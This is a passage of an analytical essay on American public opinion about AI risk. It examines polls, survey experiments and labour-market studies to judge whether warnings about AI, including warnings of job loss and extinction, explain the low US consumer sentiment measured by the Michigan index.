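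Someone might think a 5% chance of extinction is intolerably high and still expect humanity to survive. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey for The Argument, a magazine, that asked a more demanding question. Of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. This was three months before Coxon's post, but the difference between 27% and 33% doesn't show that his warning frightened anyone, because the question and the group of respondents had changed too. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) gives better evidence of a recent rise in concern. It reports on a survey that began ten days after Coxon resigned and asked about AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

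Few of the people who think extinction likely treat AI as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's survey, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That means about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. People can care about more than two issues, so the headline's claim that the 25% "don't care" is unfair, but the rankings suggest that most of them don't think about AI much. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and 29% named the cost of living.

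Far more people worry about losing control of AI than about extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarised a survey of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, conducted in late September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Safety advocates can fairly claim broad support for their central demand, but respondents could have taken "human control" to mean anything from preventing extinction to having a doctor check a diagnosis.

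Many objections to data centres concern household bills and local nuisances, and people can hold them without believing that AI will become superintelligent. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their own community. When interviewers offered the opponents three possible reasons, 72% accepted electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 14% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, compared with 57% for medical research. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May only 27% of Americans thought data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. Concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

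Lists like these can remind people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about. To avoid that, YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations with people about AI. The second most common topic was whether AI's information could be trusted, which included accuracy, bias and fake media. People were fairly negative about it, at 3.5 on YouGov's ten-point sentiment scale. Misinformation may therefore matter more to people than many polls suggest, since several pollsters never ask about it.

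### Attitudes in other countries

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, and concern was lower in many of the other countries (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Italians were about as worried as Americans, but only 16% of people in South Korea were mainly concerned.

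The leading warnings are reported internationally, so South Koreans could read about Geoffrey Hinton's fears and Amodei's forecast within hours, and they use much the same technology. If hearing such warnings were enough to make people as concerned as Americans are, more countries should show that level of concern. Differences in news coverage don't obviously explain the pattern either, since European and Middle Eastern outlets in the 27-country study emphasised existential threats more than North American ones did.

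Like David Sacks's comparison between China and the United States, this one can't isolate the effect of warnings, and Pew didn't measure how many warnings each person had heard. Warnings might have a much larger effect where people don't trust their regulators. In the Pew survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The warnings could therefore contribute to American concern, but they are unlikely to explain it on their own.

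### How wording changes the answers

Poll results differ most on whether people like AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey in which 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. A few months later, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a HarrisX survey in which 56% were favourable and 36% unfavourable. In the NBC survey, 28% of respondents took neither side, compared with 8% in the HarrisX survey. But even if all of NBC's uncommitted voters had chosen the favourable answer, the total would have reached only 54%. Something else must also have contributed to the gap, such as the questions asked earlier in each survey or how each company found its respondents.

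Offering a middle option greatly affects answers to questions about harm. When Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and 39% said it did more harm. In the ABC News poll, almost everyone chose between good and bad, and 57% chose bad. Reporters could cite the ABC News poll to write that a majority of Americans think AI is harmful, or the Gallup poll to write that a majority do not.

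Polls agree much better when they ask similar questions. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the United States over ten years, and Pew asked about its effect on society over 20 years. Both let people answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative. Annenberg found 17% positive and 42% negative, compared with Pew's 16% and 40%. People seem to have fairly stable views of AI, and much of the apparent disagreement between polls comes from differences in what pollsters ask.

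Questions about concern tend to produce high figures because it is easy to say yes to them. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 44% of people were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, yet 79% said they were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. A critic who says the public is frightened and an investor who says it isn't can each quote a figure from this survey in support.

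### Where the beliefs come from

A poll records what people believe at a particular time, but seldom how they came to believe it. In the 11 months over which Quinnipiac's figure for jobs rose 14 points, Amodei issued his forecast and Shumer's essay spread. The share of Americans who had used AI for research also rose from 37% to 51%, so many more people had seen what the software could do. Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) points out that the March interviews also followed reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. That news had nothing to do with jobs but could have made people warier of AI in general.

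Personal experience is an unreliable guide too. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reported the August finding that more than a quarter of young adults blamed AI for the loss of their own or an acquaintance's job, but added that, according to research, the actual share of job losses due to AI is smaller. A young man whose employer dismissed him to save money might blame AI because he has read that it is taking jobs like his, or because his manager said so. He might then be unable to separate what happened to him from the explanation he had read or heard.

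Employers and AI companies also send messages that aren't warnings. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers. They could have learned that from a safety group's video or from the companies' own advertisements.

In Quinnipiac's survey, people who said they knew more about AI had stronger feelings about it, both negative and positive. Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Twelve percent of the first group were very excited about AI, compared with 3% of the second. Hearing more warnings could explain the greater concern but not the greater excitement.

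## Whether hearing a warning changes economic expectations

In an information experiment, a computer assigns survey respondents to groups at random, each group reads something different, and everyone answers the same questions. If the groups are large, random assignment spreads cheerful people, anxious people and people who follow the news closely about evenly across them. If the groups' answers then differ, it is most likely because of what they read.

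Such differences can make poll results misleading. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gives the example of natural optimists, who may expect AI to replace many jobs and also expect the economy to grow quickly. Belief in job loss would then be correlated with economic confidence, even if neither caused the other.

The experiments so far suggest that a single forecast slightly changes people's beliefs about AI, but that any effect on their expectations for the wider economy is too small or too uncertain to detect.

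### Forecasts that AI will replace jobs

Aoki, Park and colleagues came closest to testing the economic claim in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In May and June 2024, they surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, all in office, technical or creative jobs. They excluded anyone who expected AI to replace none or all of the jobs, which left 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

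Participants first estimated what share of jobs generative AI, which produces text and images, would replace within one, five and ten years. They also forecast growth, investment and inflation. One group then read that, according to a well-known study, AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another group read the same sentence with 47% instead of 14%. Both groups answered the questions again.

The two figures came from research on how many jobs are "exposed" to automation. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought participants would find "exposed" ambiguous, which made the claim starker than the original. Even so, 14% was probably good news to many participants, since the typical American had expected AI to replace 33% of jobs within ten years. The experiment therefore compares a mild forecast with a severe one. A third group read about astronomy instead, which would have allowed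 a comparison with no forecast, but the published analysis omits that group.

People barely changed their minds. For every percentage point by which the figure they read exceeded their own ten-year estimate, Americans raised that estimate by an average of 0.07 of a point. Someone who had expected AI to replace 27% of jobs, and then read 47%, would have gone up to about 28.4%. The Japanese raised their estimates slightly more, by 0.11 of a point. Americans who had read 47% expected AI to replace 36.9% of jobs within ten years, about three points more than the 33.7% expected by those who had read 14%.

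Nearly half of the Americans didn't change their ten-year estimate. On the one-year question, 55% kept their estimate, and about a fifth moved away from the figure they had just read. Many were already confident in their estimates. For the one-year estimate, 82% in the United States said they were, compared with 35% in Japan.

Aoki and colleagues then estimated how much people's other expectations changed when the message made them expect AI to replace one more percentage point of jobs. The table gives these effects for the following year. Growth, investment and inflation are in percentage points, and demand for the respondent's own job is on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks an effect that passes the loosest of the usual statistical tests, which has a 10% chance of a false alarm.

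| Expectation for the next year | US, all | US, with a degree | US, without a degree | Japan, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.06 | −0.34 | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| Private investment | −0.11 | −0.66* | +0.37 | +0.15 |
| Inflation | −0.07 | −0.37 | +0.23 | +0.26* |
| Demand for own job | −3.4* | −8.3* | +0.6 | +0.5 |

On average, Americans who came to expect more job replacement didn't expect significantly lower growth, investment or inflation. They did expect weaker demand for their own work over the next year, though not over five or ten years. Most of that effect came from graduates, who also expected their jobs to require less skill. Aoki and colleagues suggest that graduates saw more of the technology, since 87% said their workplaces had adopted generative AI, compared with 75% of other workers.

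In Japan, the same belief raised expected inflation. High earners also came to expect faster growth, and workers became more willing to use AI. Aoki and colleagues think Japanese respondents may have associated job replacement with a surge in investment, which would mean that a forecast critics would call frightening led some people to expect a boom.

These estimates are shaky because the messages changed beliefs so little. Economists measure how strongly a random message moved a belief with the first-stage F-statistic, which they usually want to exceed 10. Aoki and colleagues report American values of 5.5 to 8.1 for a closely related part of their analysis. They also tested many groups, outcomes and time periods. Of 291 American estimates, 13 pass the loosest significance test, whereas about 29 would pass on average if job-loss beliefs had no effect on any outcome. The result for graduates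 may still be real, but somebody should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond more strongly when AI is expected to replace workers sooner. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group saw no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. They also didn't increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. But taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group.

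So a warning raised fear about jobs somewhat, but making the danger seem closer didn't raise it further. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The difference may also be due to chance, since two effects of almost the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance.

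According to the university's account, people's economic outlooks hardly changed. But the questions it describes were about when AI would automate jobs, how worried people were, and which policies they supported. None was about growth, prices or household finances, so the experiment supports a modest link from job-loss warnings to job worries, but not to consumer sentiment.

Both experiments took place in the spring of 2024, a year before Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Americans have since heard far more about AI's effect on jobs. Another forecast might now affect them less because they have heard similar ones, or more because they have watched AI improve.

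Employers can react to the same news quite differently. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and showed a randomly chosen group of them an official estimate of the share of core tasks in their profession that a computer could already do. The estimate was 100% for tax clerks and 80% for certified tax assistants. The advisers had guessed much lower. After seeing the estimate, they raised their guesses and expected higher revenue and profits, but very little extra for wages. They didn't change their short-run hiring or firing plans, and Germany's largest collection of job advertisements showed no change in their vacancies.

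Tax advice is an unusual business, because a German fee schedule largely fixes prices and clerks had been scarce for years, so an owner gains by serving more clients with the same staff. Still, the advisers' optimism shows that people can believe a forecast of automation without becoming gloomy, depending largely on whether they expect to own the software or compete with it.

### Headlines about extinction

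Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings much closer to those of AI safety advocates. They asked whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics of the movement fear. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

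The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the February experiment, and by 0.25 in the larger one in June. The effect was weaker when the question used a ten-point scale, and that result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

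There was no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after correction. In June the difference had disappeared.

Critics who blame extinction warnings for economic gloom might argue that fear of catastrophe spreads to more ordinary worries. Job losses were among the immediate harms that concerned people most. In February, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 of a point. In June the increase was only 0.12, which was not significant after correction. Some fear may therefore spread from extinction to jobs, but if so, the effect is small and hard to reproduce.

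Even a reliable effect of that kind would not have shown that warnings change economic expectations. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their experiments, including feelings towards AI and willingness to sign a petition, but they didn't ask people what they expected for growth or for their own finances.

### Fear among workers who use AI

Workers can become afraid of AI by using it, without reading any forecast. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026, asking how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. By comparison, in a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within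 one year at 13% on average.

A minority with high estimates pulls the average up. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%. Among those who used it, 40% put the chance below 5% and a tenth put it above 50%.

Fear increased with use. Workers who used AI in their jobs gave an average probability of 25%, compared with 18% for everyone else. Among users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a probability 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people of similar age, education and occupation. Nearly half of the less fearful users relied on AI for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology.

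Hartley and colleagues infer that people learn what AI can replace by watching it work. A chatbot seems like a helpful assistant when it tidies up a memo. But a programmer who watches it write a working program in a minute could plausibly become afraid, because it is doing the main part of a programmer's job.

This doesn't rule out warnings as a cause, though. Nobody randomly assigned these workers to use AI, and those who use it for 20 hours a week probably also read more about it. Hartley and colleagues controlled for occupation and demographics but not for what people had read or watched. Fear might also cause the heavier use, if frightened workers practise more to avoid falling behind. Aoki and colleagues found some evidence of that in Japan, where a one-point rise in expected job replacement made people 4.9 points more likely to say they would use AI at work.

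The 18% figure is also hard to explain by experience alone. People who don't use AI at work have had less chance to learn from it, yet they rate their risk almost as high as users do. Much of their fear must come from elsewhere, perhaps from colleagues, employers, news reports or using a chatbot at home. A warning can also change what an experience means. A bookkeeper who has heard that AI will replace bookkeepers may see a threat in software that would otherwise have seemed merely convenient.

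*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, complicates the idea that more experience with AI means more fear of it. In the national survey of household heads it uses, the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Among workers with some exposure to AI, worry was highest for those who were neutral about whether it had made them more productive, at an estimated 21%. It was only about 6% both for those who strongly agreed that it had and for those who strongly disagreed.

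That pattern doesn't contradict Hartley and colleagues, who measured hours and tasks rather than benefits. But neither group of researchers can tell how much of the fear would remain if the workers had never heard a forecast. In the Boston survey, workers in consumer and leisure services were the most likely to worry about their own jobs, although the best-known forecasts were mostly about office work. Yet no respondents with doctorates or professional degrees were worried in 2024, and more than a tenth were in 2025, the year of Amodei's forecast. Some of these categories must have included few people, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

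### What has happened to jobs so far

If AI were already causing mass layoffs, the layoffs would be enough to explain workers' fear without any warnings. Hartley and colleagues looked for such layoffs by comparing occupations according to how much of their work a language model could speed up. They found no statistically significant fall in job advertisements or rise in job loss in the more exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT.

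Their results do not rule out some damage. For each ten-point difference in predicted AI use, they rule out a fall in advertisements of more than about 8%, and a rise of more than 0.37 of a percentage point in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. That share is normally about 1.1%, so an increase of up to a third is still possible. When they used Anthropic's measure of exposure instead, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11%. They distrust that result because the measure depends partly on actual use of AI, which may be highest at companies that are already cutting costs. Their advertisement data also end in February 2025 and their layoff data in November 2025, before many of the systems workers now use existed.

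With later data, the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) similarly found no sign that an occupation's exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The strongest evidence of harm is about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for several million American workers. They also find no widespread displacement, but between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈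 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

Companies have opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing existing staff. That helps reconcile the Stanford findings with the null result on layoffs, because graduates who are never hired don't appear in layoff figures. In November, Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects on the wider economy may also be showing up as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

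Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They have also changed their headline measure. The earlier one adjusted for events at particular companies, and it has become more sensitive to how they process the data. In favour of an AI effect, the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

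Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the damage in unemployment. The rate among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed didn't change this result. Both findings could be correct if young people who can't get work as programmers are taking jobs in shops and hospitals. They would count as employed but might well be gloomy.

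In March 2026, workers estimated on average that they had a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. That looks much too high by the record so far, but the period they were asked about runs until March 2028. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell whether the fear is a correct forecast or a misreading of the technology. For young people in particular, a year of unanswered job applications could explain a bleak outlook whether or not they had heard any warning.

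### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed people an extinction warning and then measured their consumer sentiment. Hoes and Gilardi used extinction headlines but didn't ask about the economy, while Aoki and colleagues did ask about it but used job forecasts. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects, but they wanted to explain why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue.

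Two trials registered in 2026 would help test the job-loss version of the claim. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. They would then ask participants about the labour market, the wider economy and their own prospects. Half of the participants would first see a phrase reminding them of advances in AI, to test whether just thinking about AI makes people gloomier. The trial was due to finish in June, but its registry entry had no results by October.

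*AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026) asks 645 American workers to imagine a 50% chance of losing some of their tasks and 40% of their earnings. Half are told that the tasks would go to an AI system, and the rest that they would go to another person. All then rate their satisfaction with their finances from 0 to 10. Since the money at stake is the same, a lower score in the AI group would mean that workers feel worse about their finances when the risk comes from AI. The study runs until May 2027 and had no results when it was registered in August. Neither trial mentions extinction.

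A decisive experiment would randomly assign a representative sample of adults to at least five groups. The first would watch a real video about extinction from an AI safety organization, with no mention of jobs. The second would watch an executive's forecast of mass unemployment, and the third a warning that AI shares are about to crash. The fourth would watch something equally frightening but unrelated to AI or the economy, such as a film about an asteroid, and the fifth would watch something dull.

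Everyone would then answer the five questions behind the Michigan index, in their usual wording. These ask whether people are better off than a year ago, whether they expect to be better off a year from now, how business will do over the next year and the next five years, and whether it is a good time to buy large household goods. These questions would have to come before any about AI, to avoid reminding the groups that had seen nothing about AI. Researchers should ask them again a few weeks later, because a video can briefly lower someone's mood without changing how they see the economy.

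If sentiment fell after the extinction video but not after the asteroid film, critics of the safety movement would have the evidence they now lack. A fall after both would suggest that frightening news of any kind lowers sentiment. If only the job forecast had an effect, that would support Robert Shiller's complaint about company leaders, but not extending the complaint to groups that warn about extinction.

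The experiment would have to be large because the effects found so far are small. With You's 645 participants, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. To detect a difference of 0.1 with the same reliability, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all. To detect 0.05, they would need four times as many.

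A single video also can't reproduce months of headlines, and people in the control group have already heard plenty of warnings. A field experiment could solve part of this problem because it would include the effects of seeing a message repeatedly and discussing it with friends. Safety groups already pay for online videos, so one of them could promote its videos in randomly chosen cities for two months while researchers surveyed residents there and elsewhere.

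Safety advocates and their critics should agree on the videos and the analysis before anyone collects responses. Otherwise, whichever side dislikes the result will say, perhaps rightly, that the warning was too weak or too sensational to represent real warnings.

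## How much of the gloom in consumer surveys AI fear could explain

Fear of AI may have lowered American consumer sentiment a little in 2026, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gloom. Respondents to the Michigan survey began to mention AI unprompted, and more of their comments about it were negative than positive. But the Michigan index rose in the same months. High prices and distrust of the government's economic policy fit the size and timing of the gloom better.

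### How the Michigan index works

Each month the University of Michigan surveys about 1,000 households, picked at random from US postal addresses outside Alaska and Hawaii. The households answer about 50 core questions and also explain their views in their own words, according to the university's *Survey Description*. Only five of the questions count towards the overall index. Two of them, on whether people are better off than a year ago and whether it is a good time to buy major household items, make up the index of current conditions. The other three make up the index of expectations and cover the family's own finances in a year's time, how the country will do financially over the next 12 months, and whether the next five years are more likely to bring continuous good times or periods of widespread unemployment or depression.

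To score a question, the university subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and adds 100. If 30% of people say they are better off than a year ago, 45% say they are worse off and the rest see no change, the score is 85. The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the formula that combines the five scores:

Index = (sum of the five scores ÷ 6.7558) + 2.0

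The 6.7558 comes from 1966, the base year, and the 2.0 corrects for changes in the survey's sample design in the 1950s.

The index would be 76 if favourable and unfavourable answers balanced on every question, so its twenty-year average of 78 reflects an almost even split. At 52, roughly the level in the summer of 2026, unfavourable answers outnumber favourable ones by about 32 percentage points on the average question.

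The formula uses only the direction of each answer, not its strength. Someone who expects a slightly worse year because petrol is expensive lowers the index as much as someone who expects AI to cause a depression. A warning that terrifies a person who was already pessimistic on all five questions therefore has no effect on the index. A warning can lower the index only by changing the answers of people who would otherwise have given neutral or favourable ones, and in 2026 there were fewer such people than usual.

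Small movements in the University of Michigan's index may be due to chance. The university doesn't consider a monthly change statistically significant unless it is at least 4.8 points. The preliminary reading each month is even less reliable because it typically uses about 420 interviews, according to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### When the gloom began

The index fell from 88.3 in April 2021 to 50.0 in June 2022 as inflation rose. That remained the record low until May 2026, according to Material+'s *Consumer Pulse (June 4, 2026)* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the 2022 low. The index recovered to 79.4 by March 2024, then fell again, most steeply in the year after Donald Trump's election.

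| Month | Index | Current conditions | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 71.8 | 63.9 | 76.9 |
| July 2025 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 57.7 |
| November 2025 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| May 2026 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| June 2026 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| July 2026 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| October 2026 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 48.8 |

After July 2026, the index fell to 51.7 in August and 48.1 in September, barely changed in October, and then rose to 51.5 in November and 55.7 in early December.

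Economists disagree about when consumer sentiment first fell below the level the economy seemed to justify. Brookings' *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment* finds signs of this gap in the late 2010s. In 2018 the Michigan index fell below the Conference Board's measure of consumer confidence, and after a brief rebound it fell sharply behind again. The economist Justin Wolfers dates the gap to 2020, and Kyla Scanlon dates the vibecession to the summer of 2022. All three dates are earlier than ChatGPT and the best-known AI warnings, so those warnings can't have opened the gap.

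AI warnings could still have added to the gloom later. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten proposed disregarding any explanation of the vibecession that can't account for the drop in consumer sentiment in 2021. That rule is too strict, because people can be gloomy about inflation one year and about something else four years later. But anyone who blames AI still has to show what changed after people began worrying about it.

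### What respondents said about AI

In January 2025 fewer than 1% of respondents brought up AI. By July 2026 at least 10% had done so in each of three consecutive months, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence rises for second straight month* (2026). In the university's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026), Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, put the share at about 13% (about 130 people in a survey of 1,000 households) and said "virtually no one" had mentioned AI a year earlier.

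Most of them mentioned AI when they described economic news they had heard. Some thought it would raise productivity or the value of their investments. Others expected it to eliminate jobs or make it harder for young people to find work, and some worried that data centres would push up local electricity prices. Hsu said that "negative comments on AI outweigh positive comments", but gave no figures. She did not list extinction among the subjects people raised in either of her accounts.

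These findings give the economic claim some support. Hardly anyone connected AI with the economy in early 2025, but it later became a common topic, and people were mostly repeating news rather than describing their own experience. That news could have included Dario Amodei's job forecasts, but it could equally have included layoffs, record share prices or a local fight over a data centre. Hsu didn't say how often people mentioned a forecast.

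Far more people complained about prices. In July, 50% said unprompted that high prices were eroding their personal finances, down from 56% in June. Nearly a third mentioned petrol, usually because of what they had paid for it themselves. Hsu called AI "far less important" than petrol for people's views of the economy. The figures for prices and AI aren't quite comparable. The university counted any mention of AI during the interview, hopeful or fearful, but the 50% includes only people who said prices were hurting them, so the comparison makes AI look more important than it was.

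Between May and July, while mentions of AI stayed at 10% or more, the index rose by 10.4 points. Petrol had become cheaper after a ceasefire in the Middle East, and the University of Michigan reported that people's expectations for their own finances improved by 15% in June. Cheaper petrol clearly had a larger effect on sentiment than worry about AI did, though sentiment might have risen further without that worry.

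AI also made some respondents more cheerful. Hsu said it had helped drive the stock market to record highs, and that people with large shareholdings were much more optimistic than those with few or no shares. If AI raises the mood of shareholders and lowers that of office workers, its overall effect on the index depends on how many people in each group change their answers.

### Fears of an AI bubble

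Hsu's October summary on the Surveys of Consumers website discussed prices, borrowing costs and frustration over the cost of living, but not AI. In November she reported growing anxiety about an AI bubble, and she repeated this when the university published its final figures on 20 November, according to dpa-AFX's *USA* (2026). Sentiment among the largest shareholders had fallen by 5% in the preliminary survey, as Ehsan reported, while households with less wealth had become more cheerful. The overall index rose by 3.5 points that month. Hsu said lower petrol prices had given some relief to people with little wealth.

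The preliminary interviews ended on 2 November, three days before the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 4.4% in a day. The final November figure was half a point higher than the preliminary one, when it should have been lower if the fall had badly frightened ordinary households. The midterm elections in the same period may have hidden some of the effect, but the effect can't have been large.

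### What a shift of 10% would do

Suppose AI caused 10% of respondents to change their answers from favourable to unfavourable on the three questions about the future. On each question, the favourable share would fall by 10 points and the unfavourable share would rise by 10, so the score would fall by 20. The three scores together would fall by 60, and dividing by 6.7558 gives a drop of 8.9 points in the index. If the same people changed their answers to all five questions, the scores would fall by a total of 100 and the index by 14.8 points.

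Those would be large effects. *It's Not the Economy. It's Who's Running It* (Wolfers 2026) estimates how sentiment moved with inflation and unemployment in the past. By that relationship, the index should have been about 82 in summer 2026, but it was about 52. A shift on three questions would account for 30% of this 30-point gap, and a shift on all five for about half. For AI to explain the whole gap, about a fifth of respondents would have had to change all five answers because of it.

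The example shows how the index responds, but it isn't an estimate of AI's effect. About 10% of people mentioned AI, some of them hopefully, and nobody knows how many changed an answer because of it. If AI made 8% of respondents pessimistic on the three questions and 5% optimistic, the index would fall by only 2.7 points, too little to be significant in a single month.

Many people who mentioned AI negatively may already have been pessimistic. A woman who expects a bad year because her rent has gone up, and adds that AI might take her job, would have given the same answer without AI. A person who moves from a neutral answer to an unfavourable one because of AI lowers the score half as much as a person who moves from favourable to unfavourable. If AI had moved all 10% from neutral to unfavourable, the three-question effect would be 4.4 points.

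AI may be making more people gloomy than the number who mention it, however. A copywriter who has lost clients to chatbots might complain about "the job market" without naming AI. Someone else might feel anxious about the future after months of alarming headlines without knowing why. Interviews that ask people for their reasons will miss both.

Comparing July 2025 with July 2026 gives a rough check. Over that year, mentions of AI rose from almost none to about 13%, and the overall index fell by 6.5 points. The expectations index fell by only 2.3 points, while the index of current conditions fell by 13.2. The three questions about the future accounted for only about 1.4 points of the overall fall. If AI was responsible, expectations should have fallen most, because nearly everything people said about AI concerned the future.

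If AI had caused 10% of people to change their answers to those three questions, something else must have raised the index by about 7.5 points to offset the effect. That is possible, since share prices had soared and expectations in July 2025 were already low after a spring of tariff announcements. But a smaller AI effect is more plausible because less would have had to offset it. Warnings could explain only part of any effect, since people also learn to fear AI from their employers and from using it.

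### Prices that never came back down

When inflation falls, prices usually keep rising, only more slowly. Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, argues that households were looking at price levels while economists focused on the inflation rate. In April 2026, the essentials that Americans regularly buy cost about 10% to 15% more than their pre-pandemic trend would have predicted. Hsu similarly argues that people compare today's prices with what they used to pay, rather than with last month's prices.

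Morris built a measure of these "excess prices" from food, housing and vehicles. For each month, he extended an earlier price trend and calculated how far actual prices were above it. He then divided the result by average inflation over the previous ten years, on the theory that a jump in prices shocks people more when they are used to stability.

Morris tested his measure of excess prices by fitting models to data up to 2016 and using them to predict sentiment afterwards. A model with only unemployment, inflation and share prices had a typical error of 21.4 points after 2020. Adding excess prices reduced the error to 8.7 points. When he tested both models on 1972 to 1983, they did about equally well, which is some evidence that he hadn't found a formula that suits only the 2020s.

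Morris chose the components of his measure after seeing how badly the usual models had performed, so the test is less independent than it looks. The price level also changes too slowly to explain every drop in the index. He reports that the model still missed by about 5 points in 2025. Fear of AI could explain part of that gap, as could tariffs or anything else the model omits.

The price explanation also fits October's drop in sentiment, which was steep among people with lower incomes and smaller shareholdings. Hsu pointed out that these people have less money to absorb higher prices. The best-known AI forecasts were about threats to office workers, many of whom earn more.

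### Testing whether the media caused the gloom

Morris then considered an objection similar to the argument about AI warnings, that gloomy news might be the real cause of people's complaints about prices. He compared a measure of the tone of economic news in newspapers with the share of Michigan survey respondents who said high prices had worsened their finances. News tone explained only about 14% of the variation in these complaints. The variation it didn't explain still predicted consumer sentiment better than news tone alone did.

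This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price complaints come from the same interviews as the index. Anyone who says high prices have made them worse off has already given an unfavourable answer to one of the index's five questions, so these complaints are bound to predict the index well, whatever caused them.

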